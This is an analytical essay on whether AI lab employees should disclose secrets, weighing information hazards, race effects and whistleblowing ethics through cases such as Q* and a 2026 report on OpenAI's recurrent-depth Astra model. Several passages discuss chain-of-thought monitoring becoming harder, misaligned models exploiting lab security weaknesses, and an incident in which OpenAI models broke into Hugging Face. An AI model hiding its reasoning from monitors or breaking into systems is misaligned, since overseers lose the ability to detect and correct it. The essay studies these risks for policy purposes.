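# Information hazards and race effects as reasons against disclosing AI lab secrets

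## What is the argument against disclosing an AI lab's secrets?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish some facts about their models but keep many more private, including how they train them, what unreleased versions can do, how well they guard them and what has gone wrong. On a 2024 index of openness, developers scored on average 31% for what they disclosed about reducing risks and 15% for what they disclosed about their models' effects in use, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). A lab secret is any non-public information about a lab's methods, models, security or conduct.

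Outsiders depend heavily on a lab's staff to learn of dangers inside it. In at least 90% of the cases examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault.

An AI employee's public warning can do harm even if it is true and important, a problem that most whistleblowers do not face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who discovered in 2015 that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving regulators and investors about its products, and told a state regulator. Nobody could have used his evidence to hurt anyone. Suppose instead that an employee learns that an unreleased AI model can break into hospital networks. The most convincing proof is a record of the model doing it, which a criminal would also want. Even without proof, rival labs would learn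 from the claim that such a model is within reach, and they may hurry to build one.

### Five kinds of lab secret

The harm from disclosing a secret depends largely on what it is about. Some secrets concern what the company and its managers did or failed to do. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan cited a 2022 statement in which OpenAI described risk analysis before deployment as standard practice. An employee who saw a model released without that analysis could reveal the omission, the date and the name of the manager who approved it, and a rival could not use those facts to build anything.

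Other secrets concern whether a capability exists. In November 2023 Reuters reported that a letter to OpenAI's board about an AI breakthrough had contributed to Altman's brief removal. Such news can serve as an existence proof, showing that something works without showing how to do it. Labs sometimes release this kind of news themselves. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that Anthropic announced a large jump in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model.

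Disclosing a safety concern can also reveal an algorithmic insight, which is knowledge of a design or training method that gives better models for the same computing power. Suppose an employee believes that a new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. The employee has to describe the method to explain the worry. If the method also halves the cost of training, every competitor can use the description to cut its own costs.

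Disclosing a lab's security weaknesses can also be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works for the outside evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If someone had published the details before Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities, thieves or a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could have used them. Charnock and colleagues list such models among the possible beneficiaries when a lab reveals how its safeguards work.

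The last kind is a dangerous finding made by a model. Suppose a lab tests a model on biology and the model works out a change that would make a known virus spread more easily. The employee wants the world to know that the model can do this, and the clearest evidence is the change itself.

Warnings will often mix information about conduct with technical details. But an employee can report that managers left a serious security hole open for six months without saying where it is.

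### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the general problem, defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and five of those forms matter for lab secrets.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code and the exact steps of an attack are also details of this kind.

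An idea hazard needs no such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. An existence proof, which shows only that something is possible, can also be hazardous because it makes others more likely to try and to succeed. Algorithmic insights are hard to sanitise because a competent rival may need only a one-sentence description and no code.

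Drawing attention to a fact can create a risk, called an attention hazard, even when the fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among a vast number of possible methods, so a warning that singles out the most potent one shortens the search. An insider therefore cannot show that a disclosure is safe just by showing that every fact in it was already public, though prior publication surely lowers the risk.

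A template hazard arises when people copy a process or a way of organising work. Charnock and colleagues raise a version of this, noting that a lab that describes how it uses its own models could reveal where in the training pipeline it uses them.

A signalling hazard is the risk that a message, or the act of sending it, reveals something about the sender. If a lab moves much of its computing power from customers to its own research, rivals may infer that the research is going well, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such news could push competitors to speed up their own. Trying to keep a secret can also reveal information. A lab that sues a leaker, for example, may confirm the leak. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter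 Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Put together with the five kinds of secret, these distinctions give a rough ranking.

| Kind of secret | Main hazards | Who could use it | Usual size of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Template, signalling | Hardly anyone | Small |
| Existence of a capability | Idea, attention, signalling | Rival labs and states deciding what to attempt | Moderate, and less if others already expected it |
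| Algorithmic insight | Idea, data | Organisations able to train large models | Large where the method is both new and easy to copy |
| Security weakness | Data, attention | Thieves, spies, possibly a misaligned model | Large until the lab repairs it |
| Dangerous finding made by a model | Data, idea | Anyone with the skill to apply it | Potentially the largest, and hard to undo |

Even disclosures about conduct can discourage frank discussion. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. It found that publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Lab employees may likewise stop writing down their worries if they expect every internal message to leak.

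It also matters who suffers the harm. Bostrom separates the risk that an enemy grows stronger from the risk that a competitor does, and treats the theft of a firm's intellectual property as a case of the latter. A lab that loses a trade secret (commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret) is harmed, but the public may lose nothing and may even gain from cheaper products. Companies tend to conflate the two kinds of harm. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's risks while taking care to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", in the words of Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.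 That fear is reasonable, but it concerns harm to the company. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Katyal describes how secrecy can harm others. Courts have refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them, and Katyal proposes whistleblower protection as one way round such secrecy.

Bostrom also accepts that some harm is rightful. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is an information hazard for the criminal, but everyone else is better off. A lab that has to answer to a regulator for a skipped test is in a similar position. Bostrom catalogues ways information can do harm, but he does not assess how common or serious those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. If a disclosure fits one of his categories, that is only a reason to examine it more closely.

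### Harm from disclosure in the ethics of whistleblowing

Philosophers have long argued over when an employee may report concerns outside the organisation. Employees can report to a superior, a supervisory authority or, through the media, the public, and going to the public raises the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). Many writers think whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty. Others say employees owe none, because employment is only an exchange of labour for money.

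Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. For Bok, the employee has to weigh loyalty against that interest, a conflict that *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing* applies to computer scientists in particular. But when disclosing a lab's secrets could help someone build a weapon, there are public-interest reasons both for and against disclosure, so even an employee who feels no loyalty to the company has a reason to hesitate.

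Richard De George's account, which rests on preventing harm, is the standard one. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger makes reasonable.
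4. The employee has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee can reasonably expect that speaking out will probably avert the harm, and that the overall cost of doing so will be acceptable.

The conditions that matter for information hazards are those about evidence and cost, and in an AI lab they conflict. Stronger proof is likely to contain more that others can use, so an employee with strong evidence may do badly on cost. De George's wording eases this conflict somewhat, since it requires the employee to have convincing evidence but not to publish it.

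If a disclosure would do too much harm, the employee may lose only the duty to speak, or also the permission. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* presents the opening conditions as tests of when an employee may speak. On the usual reading of De George, evidence and likely success then decide whether the employee must. That works well when the employee bears the harm. Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Morality does not normally demand such sacrifices, though a brave person may choose to make them. But nobody can make that choice on behalf of strangers. If a warning would give someone else a better weapon, that counts against the permission to speak as well as the duty.

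Michael Davis argues that a theory of whistleblowing based on preventing harm fits the actual cases poorly. Whistleblowers, he says, usually suffer badly, often expose wrongs that did no obvious harm, and seldom prevent the harm they do expose. For example, the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified about the Challenger space shuttle after it had exploded, too late to save the crew. Davis would have the obligation to blow the whistle "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). On his account, employees must speak when they believe that their firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it. Defenders of De George answer that Davis misread both the theory and the cases.

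On Davis's view, an employee's duty to disclose does not lapse just because rivals would profit, since the duty never depended on a balance of harms. But the view covers only wrongdoing, and a model may turn out to be dangerous without anybody having done wrong. It also covers only current insiders, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many people find counterintuitive because it excludes Edward Snowden. Harm from disclosure still matters on this view when causing it would make the whistleblower complicit in another wrong, as when an employee tries to avoid complicity in a careless release by publishing the recipe for a pathogen.

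### What the "Right to Warn" signatories conceded

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, and eight had already left their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight, had set the effort in motion by speaking publicly about concerns at OpenAI, according to the whistleblower-support group AIWI. The signatories argued that labs hold a great deal of non-public information about risk, that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from sharing it, and that ordinary whistleblower protection does little good because it covers illegal acts while many AI risks are not yet regulated. (California has since passed a law that protects some such reports.)

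Even people with this much interest in disclosure accepted limits on it. They asked labs to let staff raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent expert body, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". They agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent body, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. They also asked labs not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

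The concession protects only property, and the letter does not discuss rivals who might catch up or criminals who might learn a technique. It also leaves unclear what should happen when a training method is both a trade secret and the confidential information that shows the risk. The signatories would protect the method as a trade secret but, if all else failed, excuse its release as evidence of the risk. The answer depends on the words "appropriately" and "unnecessarily", which the letter does not define. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for policing such agreements, sets a firmer limit. Protected whistleblowers could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but could hand over models, data or code only through technology that preserves confidentiality.

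### The argument for silence

The case against disclosure, in a form that would bind even an employee who cares only about the public, runs as follows.

1. The disclosure would give rivals, criminals or foreign states something they can use, appreciably sooner than they would otherwise have had it.
2. Or it would have a race effect: developers would work faster or less carefully because of what they had learned about one another.
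3. The result would be serious harm to the public, over and above any loss to the lab.
4. The employee could not avoid this harm with a redacted disclosure, a warning without the dangerous details, because what remained would fail to convince anyone.
5. Nor could the employee avoid it with a confidential disclosure, a report only to a recipient bound to keep it secret, because no such recipient would both keep the secret and act on it.
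6. The expected harm is greater than the harm that the warning would probably prevent.

Therefore the employee should stay silent.

The argument needs only one of the first two premises, but all of the other four. Premise 5 matters more than labs usually admit, because without it the conclusion forbids only publication and leaves the employee free to go to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues would dispute premises 4 and 5 for most information about models in internal use, because they think labs can deal with most of the risk by publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. But they have in mind disclosures that a lab plans and approves. A lone employee has no non-disclosure agreement to offer the recipient and may have no colleague to ask which details are dangerous. A follower of Davis would instead deny that the comparison of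 harms in premise 6 can settle what an employee complicit in a serious wrong ought to do.

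## Does disclosure help competitors build more capable AI?

The argument for silence assumes that a disclosure would give rivals something useful noticeably sooner than they would otherwise get it. Frontier labs hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often test the same ideas. When an employee reveals a secret, a rival may already have it or may be a year away from it.

### Three ways a secret can help a rival

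Disclosure helps competitors most when it includes the full method: the design, the training steps, the settings that made them work and, ideally, the attempts that failed. A rival that has all this can skip the research, but it must still write the code, adapt the method to its own data and chips, and train a model.

A hint narrows a competitor's search for ideas that work. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and testing them takes time and computing power. If a competitor has twenty plausible ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each, it will find the right one after ten and a half months on average. A hint that rules out all but four cuts the average to two and a half months. But a hint can also mislead a competitor and waste its time.

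A rival learns from an existence proof only that the search is worth making. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would return $200 million if it worked. At a 10% chance of success, its expected return is $20 million, less than its cost, so a manager turns it down. If news from another lab raises the chance to 60%, the expected return rises to $120 million and the manager approves it. A rival that already thought the idea was likely to work learns little from the news.

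### Calculating the head start lost

The head start lost is the time by which a disclosure brings forward a rival's use of a secret. As a formula:

head start lost = max(0, *D* − *E*)

Here *D* is the number of months from the leak until the rival would have had a working version without it, and *E* is the number of months from the leak until the rival has a working version by using it. An insider's estimate of *D* should include every route other than the leak, such as a new recruit, a published paper or the lab's own product launch. The loss cannot fall below zero, because a rival that would get there faster without the leak can ignore it.

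The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| What leaks | Months to independent discovery | Months to exploit the leak | Head start lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed method | 9 | 4 | 5 months |
| Bare existence proof | 9 | 7 | 2 months |
| Detailed method, closer rival | 6 | 4 | 2 months |
| Bare existence proof, closer rival | 6 | 7 | None |

An insider will rarely know how close a rival is, and putting a single best guess into the formula can understate the loss. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be 3 or 15 months away, which averages 9. The loss from the existence proof is then zero in the first case and 8 months in the second, or 4 months on average, twice the figure in the table. Most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that rivals are further behind than they seem.

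The formula measures how long a lab loses exclusive use of one method. If the method cuts training costs by a tenth, a rival that gets it five months early saves a tenth of its training costs for those five months, but does not move five months closer to the frontier.

### How secrets spread without whistleblowers

Rivals often catch up quickly without help from a whistleblower. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Chinese lab Z.ai released in mid-2026, ranked third among all available models on one index of general ability, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

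These comparisons are only a rough guide to *D*. They measure from a model's release, but the lab may have been using its methods for months by then. A rival may also reach the same score with better data or more computing power, without finding the secret. Developers tune their models to well-known tests too, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Still, if rivals trail by months rather than years, few algorithmic insights can give a lab an exclusive advantage for long.

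Researchers take much of the knowledge with them when they change labs. California, home to most of the US frontier labs, enforces almost no non-compete agreements, so researchers can move directly to a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers from taking documents or using protected methods, but they still remember which experiments failed.

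Rivals can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, which means training one model on text that another has produced. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing the method behind them, so a lab can lose part of its lead even if it keeps its methods secret.

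### From Q* to R1

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, went from rumour to widespread use. In November 2023, Reuters reported on the letter to OpenAI's board, which it had not seen. Reuters named the project, Q*, and said the model could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Rivals learned that some OpenAI researchers were excited about a model's reasoning, but almost nothing about how it worked.

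OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, almost ten months later, in September 2024. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it announced that the model's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think, so rivals could see where to invest.

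DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI launched o1-preview. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding, and published the weights and a description of the method. Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI also released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. No rival had released a comparable model in the ten months between the Q* reports and OpenAI's launch.

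The timing suggests that rivals learned much more from OpenAI's own product than from the leak, but it does not prove that they needed either. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1, so some of its work was independent. The leak may even have misled some people. Many outsiders guessed that Q* combined a language model with the kind of search through possible steps that game-playing programs use. DeepSeek reported that it had tried such a search and could not make it work well.

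### What an algorithmic insight is worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the combined effect of all such insights in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power as one with current methods.

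A single insight is usually worth much less than the total gain, and its value can depend on the developer's size. Earlier work estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold improvement. Most of the rest came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A small developer who had learned all of these secrets early would have gained far less than a frontier lab.

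Other insights take little computing power to use, because a developer can add them to a model that already exists. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight Alibaba model on a thousand questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. An insider judging whether small developers could use a secret should therefore ask whether it requires training a large model from scratch.

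### The Astra report

In September 2026 a news report made an algorithmic insight public as part of a safety warning. Amir Efrati, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released about two days later. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its calculations through some of its layers more than once before producing each word, so it can do more reasoning without being larger. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the reporters relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Whether that person worked at OpenAI, or meant to warn anyone, is not public.

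This was a safety warning because developers monitor their models partly by reading what the models write. A reasoning model's chain of thought, its written working, can show that it is deceiving its users or doing something nobody authorised. The more a model can work out before it writes anything down, the less of its reasoning developers can read. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

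The first reactions were severe. Hashim reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

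The same fact was a commercial secret. Hashim explains that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn notes that many businesses were then complaining about the cost of frontier models. The technique was valuable because it allowed more reasoning per written word, which also alarmed the safety researchers.

### OpenAI's reply

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply on X from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In OpenAI's defence, he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Depth is roughly how much calculation a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. He conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and becoming harder, but said the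 reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

OpenAI never fully confirmed the story. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed it, while Hashim noted that Pachocki had not denied using the technique. Other OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. But The Information's article had already mentioned that limit. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of the technique, though he points out that an ordinary model with more layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

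Rivals also learned something from Pachocki's reply. The Information had reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique, and Pachocki added a number, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* used to estimate how heavily Astra relied on the technique. Greenblatt was only partly reassured, writing that OpenAI might be limiting its use for now but could easily increase it later. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture in future, which suggests that he saw little value in keeping the general idea secret.

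OpenAI's own documents partly supported the warning. According to Raschka, the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, recorded that Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because the written reasoning was shorter and less informative. He doubts that recurrent depth was the cause, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and so tend to write less. The essay on Astra's architecture likewise finds no reason to worry more about such a model than about an ordinary one of equal depth. Its main concern is that developers could increase the depth of a looped model much more easily.

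Also, researchers had already asked for openness on this subject. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself had co-written a 2025 paper in which he and his coauthors urged developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

### What rivals already knew

The technique was not secret. Raschka traces the basic idea to a 2018 paper, *Universal Transformers*. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that his 2015 paper contained the central idea, and flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old* mocks the suggestion that anyone had been hiding it. In 2025 a research team published a detailed account of a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and The Information compared OpenAI's approach to theirs. ByteDance, the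 owner of TikTok, also built a looped model. By July 2026 anyone could download Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model whose developers had explained how they chose its settings and what had not worked.

The report did give competitors new information. The largest published looped model in July 2026 had 20 billion parameters, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes it as unclear whether the trade-offs at that size would hold at the frontier. News that OpenAI had used the technique in its flagship was evidence that they did. In the terms used above, the leak was both a hint and an existence proof. Because the hint named something in the literature, a rival could look up much of the method.

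But other frontier labs probably needed little persuading. *OpenAI新模型“Astra*, by the Chinese journalist 董, says The Information itself reported that the technique was already a popular topic inside the major labs and that Anthropic and Google might adopt something similar. If those labs were running their own trials, *D* was small for them, and the disclosure may not have reduced the head start at all.

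The value of the technique also limits how much a rival could have gained. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper described by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computing power per word, memory and numbers of parameters. It estimated that the looped models needed about 6.8% to 18% less computing power in training to reach the same performance. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival that copied the technique perfectly on the day of the report would have gained the equivalent of three and a half to ten weeks of ordinary progress.

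That estimate could be too low for OpenAI's version. The *SMELT* experiments stopped at 54 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest models, and OpenAI may have found a better variant. Z.ai makes a much bolder claim, that GLM-5.4, its own 750-billion-parameter model with the technique, performs like models with two to three trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that Z.ai published no benchmark scores for the model. Parameters also measure size, not computing power, so Z.ai's figure is hard to compare with the earlier estimate. Raschka credits most of Astra's success to better training recipes and data, and thinks The Information overestimated what recurrent depth contributed.

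### Did rivals adopt it because of the report?

Two developers announced looped models within twelve weeks. Thinking Machines, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, described its model on November 20 in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Z.ai followed with GLM-5.4 on November 23. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes both companies on why they chose the technique. Z.ai wanted a deeper network without more parameters, and Thinking Machines wanted more reasoning in fewer words. Neither explanation mentions OpenAI or the report.

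No public evidence shows that any rival adopted recurrent depth because of the report, although the order of events suggests that the leak set off a rush. One Chinese account, 新浪网's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), presents Astra as the trigger, but it also includes evidence against simple copying. FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, had published a paper on looped models in June, about three months before the report. Z.ai had tried the technique on a 30-billion-parameter model before using it in its flagship, though the article gives no date for the trial. Astra came out about two days after the report, and interest in how it worked would have been intense even without the leak. Thinking Machines could also have learned of the idea from the literature or from former colleagues of its staff.

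The report may still have sped someone up. The evidence suggests that Z.ai began work before the report appeared. Even if it began that day, the leak would have shortened OpenAI's head start over Z.ai by five months only if Z.ai would otherwise have waited until late April 2027 to release such a model. That is hard to believe, because a free looped model had been available since July 2026 and OpenAI was promising to publish more. A loss of a few weeks is more plausible, if a hesitant manager decided to go ahead because of the report.

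By December even individuals could use the technique. In *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, Titus (2026) reported adding it to an existing open-weight model without changing the original weights. The model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.3% to 66.7%, and its score on a thirty-question mathematics exam rose by 6.7 points, or two questions. The experiment confirms that a small developer can exploit some architectural changes with few resources. But it started from a capable open model, and it came three months after the report, when much better guides were available.

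Small developers did not reach the frontier this way. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Mini with an ordinary open-weight model from Alibaba that has the same overall score. Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less computing power and cost $0.59 a task, compared with $3.53 for Alibaba's model. Some of that saving presumably comes from other differences between the two models. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 28, compared with 20 for the other two, and cost $0.15 a task.

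An insider who leaked OpenAI's training settings would probably have helped rivals much more. Training had often become unstable in published attempts to push the technique further, and no outsider had shown how to manage that instability in a model of Astra's size. Knowing the settings could have spared a rival its most expensive failed experiments. The safety warning did not depend on these details, since Greenblatt and Adler were alarmed that OpenAI was using the technique at all.

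## When does revealing a security weakness help attackers more than defenders?

A hacker who learns of a hole in a lab's defences may need only an afternoon to use it, while a rival that learns a training method may need months and a great deal of computing power. But the lab can also use the disclosure to close the hole, and other labs can check for the same one. The harm depends on which side can act sooner and on how much the disclosure includes.

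### Poor security, a particular weakness, and a way in

An employee could disclose only general failings, such as that the lab spends too little on security and that managers keep putting off repairs. A foreign intelligence agency would gain almost nothing from this, because it already wants a frontier lab's secrets and can test the defences itself. At worst, the news would attract an attacker who had assumed the lab was too hard a target. But it would also give directors, customers and officials a reason to demand better security. Many of the charges that Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made against the company in 2022 were this general.

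Revealing that a particular weakness exists is riskier. An attacker who learns that the weakness is in the contractors' login system can ignore everything else. How much that helps depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit once its location is known. In July 2024 the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito posted on X that the Mac version of ChatGPT stored users' conversations unencrypted. Fortune (2024) reported that hackers could read them with no effort. Describing the weakness was therefore enough to show attackers how to exploit it. OpenAI had patched the app by July 5, three days after the post.

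Instructions for exploiting a weakness are the most harmful part of a disclosure and usually add the least to a warning. The lab's engineers may need them to reproduce the problem, but the public doesn't need them.

AI is shrinking the difference between announcing a weakness and explaining how to exploit it. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the research institute BISI expected Anthropic's Mythos model to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. If a model can turn a vague description into a working attack, insiders prevent less harm than before by leaving out the instructions.

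### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers generally publish the flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the standard analysis of whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments also apply to AI research.

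Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another anyway. They also gain little if they do not understand it or lack the other skills and resources an attack requires. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code extends this zone to people with hardly any skill.

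Like attackers, defenders gain from disclosure only if they did not already have the knowledge and can use it. Their gain also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to distribute.

Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, so they gain less from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness that a researcher published in 2003 in master-key systems, which let one key open every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Disclosure favors attackers even more in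 nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear blast.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse were often more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they are harder to fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

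The head-start calculation counts the chance that somebody else will publish the secret anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that chance and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every research group publishes because it expects another group to publish soon, the groups make that expectation true. This is a good reason for a profession to adopt a stricter rule, but a weaker one for a lone employee with an unusual piece of evidence, since few other people face the same choice.

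The framework also covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of openness, including holding labs to account, which they say better disclosure rules should preserve. Accountability is often a whistleblower's whole purpose. A disclosure that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth making for that benefit.

### Does the contrast hold in 2026?

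Discussing a software flaw before users have installed a fix has become riskier. BISI predicted in 2026 that attackers would increasingly exploit publicly known flaws that users have not yet patched. If a patch takes three weeks to reach most users, those still waiting for it are in more danger during that time than they would have been in 2020. AI also lets attackers follow instructions that would once have been too difficult for them. In a threat report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) found that attackers who adopt AI can work faster, attack more targets and use fewer resources.

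Attackers who can use AI to find flaws learn less from a disclosure, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, says agents that find flaws can help or harm, depending on who controls them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when defenders have an advantage that may not last. More than 100 signatories made a similar point in an open letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells tools to defenders, but if it is right, the case for telling defenders about weaknesses quickly is strongest now.

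AI misuse has become easier to stop where the lab runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic detected and shut down attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, state surveillance and weapons work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). When a lab learns of a gap in such a model's safeguards, it can change them for every user at once, much as a website's owner can. However, users Anthropic blocks can move to another model, and its report can cover only the misuse it noticed.

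Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis to such models and found, again tentatively, that releasing them helps attackers more than releasing open-source software does.

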